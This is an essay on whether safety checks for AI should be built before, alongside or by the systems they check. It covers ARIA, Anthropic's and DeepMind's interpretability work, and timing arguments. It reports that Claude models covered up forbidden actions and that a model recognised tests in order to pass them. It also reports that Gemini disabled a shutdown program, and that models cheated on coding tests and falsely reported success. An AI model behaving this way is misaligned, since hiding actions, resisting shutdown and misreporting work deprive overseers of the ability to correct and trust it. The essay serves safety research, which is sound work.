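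The programme had three parts. One group of researchers would build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. A second group, with £18 million, or about 30% of the budget, would train specialised AI to use those tools. Others would apply the results in industry. One of these teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before building its mathematical models, which suggests that a world model can take a lot of expert labour, even for a single industry.

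In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning phase. Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive "by default", because AI companies would develop them anyway. He had also come to think that ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the applicants, but he had not considered cancelling so close to the application deadline until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it.

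The funding went to the tools, whose scope widened from controlling physical equipment to software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. A year later, Dalrymple's forecast looks right for proof-writing. It is harder to judge for the rest of the work, because an AI's skill at proving theorems is little evidence that it can write a sound model of a power grid.

ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for what it calls cyber-physical applications, in which software controls equipment such as a power grid. The round was meant partly to demonstrate a safer way for companies to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA, where Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, explained that rapid progress had falsified a hypothesis behind the plan, that high-risk AI with both peaceful and harmful uses might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can stop an unsafe action only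 if the AI's user sends the action through it, and people with open access to a dangerous model can bypass it.

The new thesis of May 2026 gives up the political aim, at least for now. Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had earlier suggested a formally verified firewall as a demonstration, to protect the connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now make over the internet. ARIA's 2026 funding call invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The attackers can test what the proofs cannot, because they can exploit anything that the world model left out.

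The change affects what is checked as well as who the customers are. In the original plan, the checked system was an AI, or at least the actions it proposed. Now it is a firewall, which has to withstand attacks from any AI, including one whose developer never submitted it to a check. A verified firewall is closer to Drexler's active shield than to a gatekeeper. ARIA has not abandoned the earlier use, since Ammann still lists energy and medical devices among later applications, and the same tools could serve both. ARIA also hopes that AI companies will train new models on the tools, which might speed up the development of the systems that need checking.

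The revised plan assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without anyone having to trust them blindly. A proof checker cannot catch a misleading specification, so as AI writes longer proofs, people have to put more of their effort into auditing specifications and assumptions. How much help they can safely take from AI depends on whether leading models stay reasonably steerable. Ammann lists whether the programme should assume this through 2030 as an open question.

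### Anthropic's attempt to look inside

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that nobody could stop the progress of AI but that people could change the order in which they built things. He wanted interpretability to mature before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. The long-term aim was an "MRI for AI", a kind of brain scan that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, such as tendencies to lie or seek power.

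A single artificial neuron usually responds to a mix of unrelated concepts, because a model needs to store more concepts than it has neurons. To separate these concepts, researchers at the time used *sparse autoencoders*, which look for combinations of neurons that each correspond to one concept. Anthropic's team found more than 30 million such combinations, or *features*, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would put the share found by then at 3% or less.

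The team also traced how features activate one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas helps activate the one for Texas, and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to the answer, Austin. Amodei reported that the team had found only a small number of these *circuits* by hand, and that he expected there to be millions.

There was early evidence that such work could help find faults. In one exercise, a red team gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise did not show how well the tools would work on a flaw that nobody had planted.

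In the essay, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, reliable diagnosis would come three to nine years after the AI it was needed for. Anthropic had a nearer goal, which was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

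Amodei mostly wanted to close the gap by speeding up work on the verifier. He called for more researchers and for rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. He opposed making the scans compulsory at that stage because it was not clear what a law should require. He proposed delay only indirectly, arguing that export controls on chips might give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it for interpretability.

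In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, not to wait for interpretability. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei presented the new essay as the second part of a September call for a slowdown. Amodei had evidently become more willing to delay the AI system itself, though by far less than the gap between the two dates in his 2025 forecasts.

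Three days later, Anthropic's interpretability team described in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) how its priorities had changed. Its main focus had historically been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by splitting them into components and explaining how these work together. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and over the previous year the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science, but complete understanding is no longer its main objective. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift a year before Anthropic's, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith).

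Lindsey's reasons have as much to do with new demands as with slow progress. Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what was happening inside the models at the time. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning miss any plan that the model doesn't write down, and they were becoming less dependable. Anthropic found that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

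Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language has worked better. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues described one tool for doing this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The tool uses two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the other learns to recover the numbers from that description alone. The researchers train both together and score them on how close the recovered numbers are to the originals. Leaving out important information makes recovery harder, so the descriptions become more informative during training.

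The team used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a separate trial, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than those using other methods.

However, the training does not directly reward a description for being true or even readable. A description could help the second copy recover the numbers and still mislead a human reader, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings by independent methods. An investigator can do this for a few suspicious cases, but a monitor that covers millions of conversations cannot do it for each one.

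Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That is well short of the goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. Anthropic still has a year if "by 2027" means by the end of that year, and it may not need complete understanding to reach the goal, since a test can detect a fault without explaining the whole system.

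### Planning against a moving date

A plan to finish a verifier first depends on forecasting when both the verifier and the system it will check will be ready. In these programmes, the verifier's job also changed. ARIA designed a gatekeeper for a case in which the most dangerous models might stay under their developers' control. Anthropic needed its internal checks sooner because models had started to do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Building faster would not have solved either problem by itself.

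Faster progress in AI left less time, but it also gave ARIA a better supply of AI for writing proofs, and ARIA responded by putting more money into long-term work on theory and tools. Anthropic's team instead cut back its most ambitious long-term research in favour of results within 18 months. This complicates Soares's argument that slow, conceptual work must start early. As the dangerous system gets closer, slow work becomes harder to justify, because it may not finish in time and the same researchers have more urgent things to do. Someone who accepts Soares's argument would want to protect a share of the budget from that pressure in advance.

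It also helped to have useful results before the whole plan was complete. Amodei had pointed out that each advance in interpretability improves people's ability to diagnose models. A verified firewall is likewise worth having even if no government ever requires a gatekeeper. The consensus on gatekeepers, however, could fail in most of its purpose if a few companies refused to join.

In the Anthropic case, "ready first" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the method or to the finished tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build their tool from copies of the model they want to examine, so the tool for a new model cannot exist before the model does. Researchers can develop the method in advance and try it on earlier models, but they have to train and validate the tool again for each new model. A proof checker doesn't have this limitation, because it works the same way whichever AI wrote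 the proof.

Two programmes are too few to show whether the verifier-first approach can succeed. Both started when AI was already advancing quickly, so they don't show what an effort begun 20 years earlier might have achieved. Neither had the power to make the rest of the industry wait, and neither has finished. Nobody can know what would have happened if they had kept to their original plans. ARIA, for example, cancelled its specialised AI before funding it, so nobody can compare it with the general-purpose models that made it seem unnecessary.

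## The case for building checks alongside the system

People who want checks and systems to develop together think that most checks cannot be built before the system they apply to. In their view, nobody can design a good check for a machine without knowing how it works, because how it works determines what there is to check. Anthropic's researchers, for example, cannot build their tool for translating a model's internal activity into words until they have the model. In 2014, a researcher would have had little reason to plan a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, since no leading AI system reasoned in writing. That researcher might instead have spent years on a check for a design that nobody went on to build.

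Supporters of the verifier-first view can answer that proof checkers and some specifications, such as a power line's rating, don't depend on the system's design. The argument for building checks alongside the system is therefore much stronger for interpretability tools, monitors and behavioural tests.

### Waiting for the details

The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, expects AI to develop much as energy and transport did. Many competing suppliers would sell gradually improving systems of similar ability, and people would deal with most problems as they appeared. If a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the company would soon notice and replace it. An AI in charge of a whole firm or army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But owners already face that danger from human managers and officers, and Hanson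 thinks the usual protections mostly work.

He concludes that people should not put much effort into controlling AI until they can see how it does concrete tasks. "Knowing such detail has usually been the key to controlling past systems," he writes. He adds that money saved now will pay for more analysis later. At a real return of 5% a year, $1 million would grow to about $4.3 million in 30 years, but to less than $1.2 million in three. This financial argument therefore depends on dangerous AI being a long way off.

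Robin Hanson said in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*) that people should usually wait until problems "show themselves in a substantial form", unless acting early has some special advantage. The main exception he discusses is "lumpy" progress, in which a few breakthroughs carry one team's system far beyond all the others before anyone can respond. He thinks this is unlikely because innovation across a broad field has usually been smooth.

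But gradual progress may not be enough. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* describes a decade or two of worsening accidents. People try one remedy after another, and each either fails or makes the AI less useful. Engineers may be able to reproduce a fault without knowing how to fix it. The taxi company in Hanson's example can replace its AI only if someone sells a better-behaved one.

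Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, compared AI safety to jet engine safety. In 2023, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was "as if you asked in 1930" how to make a turbojet safe, according to TechSpot. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes a version set a decade earlier: "Worrying about superhuman AI alignment today is like worrying turbojet engine safety in 1920". He expected safety to come from "a process of iterative refinement". In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that nobody would build the first transatlantic jet and fill it with passengers without testing it.

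The history of jets gives some support to building checks alongside the system. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, but did not run one until 1937. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in flight in 1954, killing 56 people, because repeated changes of pressure had weakened their cabins. A cabin section that de Havilland tested beforehand had lasted far longer than the cabins in service, but engineers had earlier put it under unusually high pressure, which made the metal more resistant to fatigue. Investigators found the fault by putting a complete Comet fuselage in a tank of water and raising and lowering the pressure until it split.

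The Comet also shows how deadly learning this way can be. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview saying that thousands of passengers had died through trial and error in aviation. Airlines could learn from those crashes because each one killed a limited number of people. Iterative refinement would fail if an early AI accident were irreversible, a possibility LeCun dismisses. He therefore disagrees with the verifier-first view mostly about how bad the first failures could be.

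His own plan for safety is close to a specification. He wants developers to build in objectives so that a system cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails, and he compares writing the guardrails to writing laws. People could start drafting the guardrails before the system exists, even if they had to revise them later.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem with waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust from untarred roads.

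The first half of this dilemma supports Hanson and LeCun, because people learn more by waiting. The second half is a reply to them, because people may lose the power to use what they learn. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem, and recommended choosing technologies that people can easily correct if the choice turns out to be wrong. For AI agents, developers could send every command through a single point now, so that someone can install a gatekeeper there later, once they know what it should look for.

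### Why Anthropic wanted the strongest models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) applied this reasoning to the company's own research. Anthropic argued that rapid progress in science is hard "without close contact with our object of study". It accepted that safety researchers might, in principle, learn enough from small models, but did not believe this was the case. It thought many of the worst problems "might only arise with near-human-level systems".

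Anthropic also pointed out that some safety methods only work on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. Researchers need to know how such methods change as models grow. Anthropic also expected that, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce compelling evidence of the danger. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, its co-founder Jared Kaplan (2023) told a US Senate forum that the company had found frontier models to be "an essential ingredient in developing new methods to mitigate the risk of AI".

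These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to strong models, but weaker reasons for a safety-minded company to build them. Kaplan argued that nominal access is not enough, because interpretability and training research require a company to develop models itself. Anthropic sells models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Outsiders can also do some of this work on models whose weights are public. Kaplan also described useful research on weak models, in which Anthropic would train a property such as deception into models too small to be dangerous, then measure how that property varies with model size.

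Anthropic acknowledged a "difficult trade-off" in doing safety research on leading models. The research might speed up the development of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying models far behind the leading ones.

Another passage in the same document is harder to reconcile with the view that checks should develop with the models. Anthropic took seriously the possibility that nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and wrote that the worst such cases "might look like optimistic scenarios up until very powerful AI systems are created". If so, a check that had worked on every earlier model could still wrongly pass the first one able to cause a catastrophe. How much researchers can learn about the next models by studying today's depends on how different they are.

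### When the work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) asked the more general question of when an hour of work on a future danger does the most good. He found one consideration that favours working later and four that favour working earlier.

The argument for later work is *nearsightedness*. The further away a danger is, the less people know about its form and how to tackle it. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may learn that another danger mattered more, that policy work would have done more good, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers may also have better tools. Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

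One reason to start early is *course setting*. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner prevents more wasted effort. *Self-improvement*, such as educating a person or making an organisation more efficient, also brings benefits for longer if it comes early. *Growth* means using work now to produce more work later, for instance by investing money or recruiting people. Ord suggested that an hour of early recruitment might produce a hundred hours of later work, although growth would level off once the most interested people had joined.

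The remaining reason is *serial depth*. Some research has to happen in order, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Ord was less certain of this reason than of the others. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, far less than Soares's 25-year pieces of research.

Ord concluded that people should concentrate on course setting, self-improvement and growth for about a decade, and leave most specific research until later. He made an exception for early research that helps show which risks are real, gives the field academic credibility, or attracts funding and recruits. His advice relied on surveys in which experts gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, which put most of the AI risk about 25 to 35 years ahead. One commenter on his post asked whether that was a long time.

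The table uses invented cases to compare an interval of 30 years with one of five.

| Consideration | Most of the risk is 30 years away | Most of the risk is 5 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Researchers can easily pick the wrong problem | Current systems are a much better guide |
| Course setting | A correction improves decades of work | A correction improves a few years of work, but a mistake leaves little time to recover |
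| Self-improvement | A four-year degree leaves 26 years to use it | A four-year degree leaves one year to use it |
| Growth | A group growing by 20% a year becomes 237 times as large, unless growth levels off | The same group becomes 2.5 times as large |
| Serial depth | A ten-year chain of research can start in 20 years | A ten-year chain of research will finish too late |

With five years left, Ord's own reasoning supports doing specific research now. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* gives the possibility of AGI within ten years as a reason to reconsider when to spend, and concludes that funders should probably be spending more now.

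Ord's advice carried a risk. Someone who planned to spend 2014 to 2024 on recruitment and then begin the research would have had little time left if powerful AI arrived in 2026 or 2027, as Amodei thought possible. This doesn't mean that the verifier-first view was right in 2014. On Ord's account, specific research becomes more valuable because the systems are nearly here and researchers can see what they look like.

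Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to prepare for AI to arrive early, even if that seems unlikely. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on its safety than if it comes late, so each extra year of work will count for more, and only people working now can do that work.

Cotton-Barratt turned this into a simple model. "Soon" meant within 20 years and "later" meant 20 to 70 years away. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the model assumes that each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of work is then ten times as valuable on top of 100 years of work as on top of 1,000. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and the medians gave:

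value of work on the early case ÷ value of work on the late case = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3

The 0.22 is the probability of early arrival divided by the probability of late arrival. The 1.5 reflects how much better people can see what the early case needs. The 10 is the total work the late case would receive divided by the total work the early case would receive. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so work on the early case was worth about three times as much as work on the late case, although early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

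The result is sensitive to both the inputs and the choice of model. Individual estimates of the last number ranged from 1.4 to 30, and that range alone would move the answer from about 0.5 to about 10. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work done now attracts further work, and in it the late case was about one and a half times as valuable as the early one. The safer conclusion is that both cases deserved some effort.

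The argument supports starting early, but not necessarily building general-purpose verifiers. Cotton-Barratt suggested that researchers preparing for AI to arrive early might have to assume a particular kind of AI, so that they would solve at least some cases. In practice, that probably means working on the kind of AI that already exists.

### Google DeepMind's change of method

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced such a choice in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but was disappointed with the progress. Over the previous year it had switched to "pragmatic" interpretability: choosing a goal that matters for advanced AI, then finding a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal. One such task is finding a flaw that other researchers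 have hidden in a model.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model took the tests. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda said this work "only became possible very recently", when models became capable enough to show the behaviour.

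The case supports both sides. Anthropic repaired its tests by working on the model that had broken them, which nobody could have done before that model existed. But the tests had been giving false passes, and while a perfect score is unusually easy to distrust, a fall to 3% might have looked like ordinary progress. The repair was also partial, so the true rate may have been higher than 8%.

The team's experience fits what Ord wrote about nearsightedness. The team spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic had used to find features, reproduce a model's activity more accurately. Nanda learned little from the first half of that year, because nobody could say how much accuracy was enough. Proxy tasks were more informative. Sparse autoencoders turned out to be good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods were better at detecting concepts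 researchers already had in mind.

Simple methods can also show whether worrying behaviour is as bad as it looks. The team studied cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a series of maths problems, disabled a program that was about to shut it down. They read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

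A proxy task is a kind of check, and it can be wrong. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a set of such examples but still miss a model that deceives people more carefully. When the available proxies are very poor, the team thinks it is usually best to wait for more capable models.

The case for building the verifier first is strongest for the problems with the worst proxies, because these may include the most dangerous ones, such as deception by a system that understands its tests better than the testers do. The team thinks AGI within two to five years is likely enough that it particularly values work that would be useful by then. If AGI does arrive that soon, a problem that can't be studied until models improve might get only a few months of research.

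Other critics think the new method will crowd out deeper science. One commenter on the team's post argued that important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from modest steps, which could greatly reduce the risk from AI without a deep theory of intelligence. Neither could prove the point, but if safety does need such a theory, researchers who expect results within ten years may never look for it.

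### The cost of waiting

Delaying superintelligence could also lead to more deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and argues that a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares creating it to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal without treatment. The patient may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

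His basic model counts only the remaining years of life of people who are already alive. They can expect another 40 years on average without superintelligence, or about 1,400 if it arrives safely. If launching it today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and safety research reduces this risk by 10% of its current value each year, the optimal wait in the model is 8.1 months. If the risk starts at 50%, the optimal wait is 9.4 years.

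In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of research at that point would reduce the risk by nearly two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and roughly four-fifths of them would have survived a launch. The reduction in risk and the added deaths are about equal, so there is no benefit to waiting longer.

Bostrom then divides the wait into two phases, before and after developers have a system they could launch. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the second phase, because researchers can then study the real system and use its abilities in their work. In his illustrative scenarios, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of this phase (just under four months), compared with 5% or 10% a year beforehand. Those first months reduce the risk as much as seven years of earlier work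 at the 5% rate. If the initial risk is 20% and developers do five years of work at the 5% rate before the system exists, the best pause afterwards is 9.4 months. Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and being ready to slow down before using it fully.

This is a numerical version of the case for late checking, but the windfall is one of the model's assumptions, not a result. Bostrom gives sensible reasons to expect one, and the repair of Anthropic's tests is a small example, though nobody has measured the windfall's size.

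Bostrom also modelled what happens when the decision to launch can depend on safety tests. In one scenario, the tests lengthened the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they shortened the wait by about two years and slightly increased the risk. Tests improved the expected outcome in both scenarios, though he stresses that their value depends on whether decision-makers act on the results.

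The model leaves out future generations. A catastrophe would prevent all their lives, while a delay of a few years would prevent few of them, so counting them would usually justify a longer wait. Bostrom also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that people live in a simulation. The acceptable risk also depends on how much superintelligence is assumed to extend people's lives. If it raised life expectancy to 1,400 years, launching immediately would be better than never launching at any risk below about 97%. If it added only 20 years, that limit would fall to 33%. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and lists ways a pause could backfire, for example by moving development to less careful countries.

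Supporters of the verifier-first view can accept that safety research will speed up once the real system exists and still object to relying on that windfall. Researchers will make better use of a few months with the system if they already have methods to try on it. They also might not get those months, since there may be no safe pause if a rival is close behind or the system is dangerous before launch. At Bostrom's illustrative rates, losing the first four months would reduce safety as much as losing seven years of earlier research.

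## The case for letting AI build the verifiers

Bostrom's "safety windfall" comes partly from using a powerful system's own abilities to make it safe. Some researchers base their whole plan on this kind of help from AI. They want to build AIs that can do research about as well as humans, then have them develop ways to align a somewhat stronger system (make it pursue what people intend) and to check it. The stronger system would then do the same for its successor, and so on up to superintelligence.

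The main attraction of letting AI build the verifiers is speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that making superintelligence safe could take a huge amount of difficult work, perhaps at short notice, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. AIs as good at research as the best people could do the same work much faster. They might even shorten Soares's 25-year pieces of research.

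Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) that people only have to align one system that can make more progress on alignment than they can, rather than solve the problem for every future system. He thought such a system would be easier to make safe than a general-purpose agent, since it could work without internet access or a lasting memory and would not need to know much biology.

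### From Superalignment to 2026

OpenAI publicly adopted the plan in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team would try, within four years, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Its goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

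To check this first AI researcher, the team planned to search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious activity inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models (*model organisms*) and confirm that its methods caught the worst of them.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power. This weakens one of Leike's arguments for the technical plan, though it is not evidence against the plan itself. He had written that once AI does the research, a company can respond to a safety problem by using more computing power, and that this is much easier to ask for than a halt to other people's work. By Fortune's account, OpenAI did not provide the computing power even though it had promised it in advance.

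Leike moved to Anthropic, where researchers were testing a version of the plan in 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes work from the company's fellowship programme. Teams of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, looked at the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

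For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The agents beat the best idea from experienced human researchers on all seven faults for which they had submitted ideas. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

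In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, and could do so only by creating training data. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is close to one round of the plan, in which a weaker model helps to align a stronger one.

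However, the agents were improving models against existing checks. In the main experiment, people chose the benchmarks (standard tests) and read roughly 25 questions and 25 model answers from each before accepting it. The results are good evidence that AI can find ways to pass a verifier people have prepared, but much weaker evidence that it can build one.

### Is checking easier than producing?

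The plan saves effort only if judging the AI's research takes people much less work than doing it themselves. Leike's principle is that "evaluation is easier than generation".

Some problems are plainly easier to check than to solve. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone given 89 and 97 can check them in under a minute. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm a formal proof, which is why Leike suggested a theorem-proving AI as an example of a safe and useful helper.

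Leike extends the principle to tasks without exact answers. Football spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and companies assess employees in far less time than the employees spend working. His closest example to alignment research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. Separate committees still agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it.

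This is weaker support than it sounds. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5% of them. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Leike says the example shows only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

He also gives exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Shoppers can't judge a nutritional supplement without a laboratory, so poor products often flood the market. Work designed to deceive may be especially hard to judge. For example, a malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it.

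The alignment researcher John Wentworth is much more pessimistic. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks this happens by default when people outsource thinking they could not do themselves. At best, the expert works out what the client really needs and ignores the rest of the request.

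Managers hire specialists whose work they could not do themselves, but they can usually wait to see the results. A mayor who can't follow an engineer's calculations can still see whether the bridge stands up. With a very powerful AI, people need to know whether its work is right before anyone relies on it.

Leike also replies that if people can't judge alignment research, human researchers face the same problem, because anyone who solved alignment couldn't convince the others. That is true, but it doesn't make the research easier to judge. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* points out that experts already disagree about which alignment research has been most useful.

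The dispute depends largely on whether the reviewer has to find flaws or rule out fatal ones. People can often confirm a flaw once it is pointed out, and AI can help point flaws out. Leike reports that AI-written critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. But suppose a long safety argument contains ten flaws, and a reviewer finds four alone and six with help. That is real progress, but the four remaining flaws could include a fatal one. To approve the argument safely, the reviewer must be confident that no fatal flaw remains.

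Checking may also become harder as the AI producing the work improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems with known answers and then judge one another's solutions. The judges were much worse at catching mistakes by strong problem-solvers than by weak ones. Better problem-solvers were generally better judges, but in some cases a strong judge was hardly more useful than a weak one. The models are now old and the problems had definite answers, so the size of the effect may differ in alignment research.

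### How an honest effort could reach the wrong verdict

Much of the worry about automated alignment research concerns sabotage by the AI. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, four researchers at AISI (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) assume that the first AI researcher is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that the plan could still produce a convincing false pass.

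In this version of the plan, each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the system, which then helps assess its successor.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between *crisp* and *fuzzy* research tasks. A task is crisp if experts can agree on whether someone has succeeded, as with proving a theorem. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, though many are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues think that safety assessments depend on at least two of these: deciding how much a test reveals about behaviour in real use, and deciding how much confidence many pieces of evidence justify together.

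Leike particularly wanted to automate work of this kind. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he said he expected the wider AI field to automate designing and running experiments. Alignment researchers would have to work out how to automate the rest, including choosing research directions.

Scientists have often misjudged fuzzy questions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Later work exposed that mistake in time for physics to recover, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error. This concern depends on how powerful the AI is. In early rounds, when a misaligned system can do only limited damage, people can still learn from a wrong verdict.

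People make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to think AI would make matters worse. Developers train AI on human approval, which tends to leave the errors that reviewers don't notice. AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an AI doing safety research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested. AI can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and people may eventually be unable to follow some of its arguments.

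The paper notes that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misreport their work, but they don't measure whether reviewers notice. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are relatively easy to catch at present.

AI researchers may also all make the same mistakes. Copies of a model share their weights and training, so a second copy is less likely than a second scientist to catch the first one's errors. Chen and colleagues' experiment had this weakness because Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed suspected cases of cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly cases where agents reran the same method hoping for a lucky score. If the model missed some kinds of cheating, the true number is higher.

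### Ten findings that share an assumption

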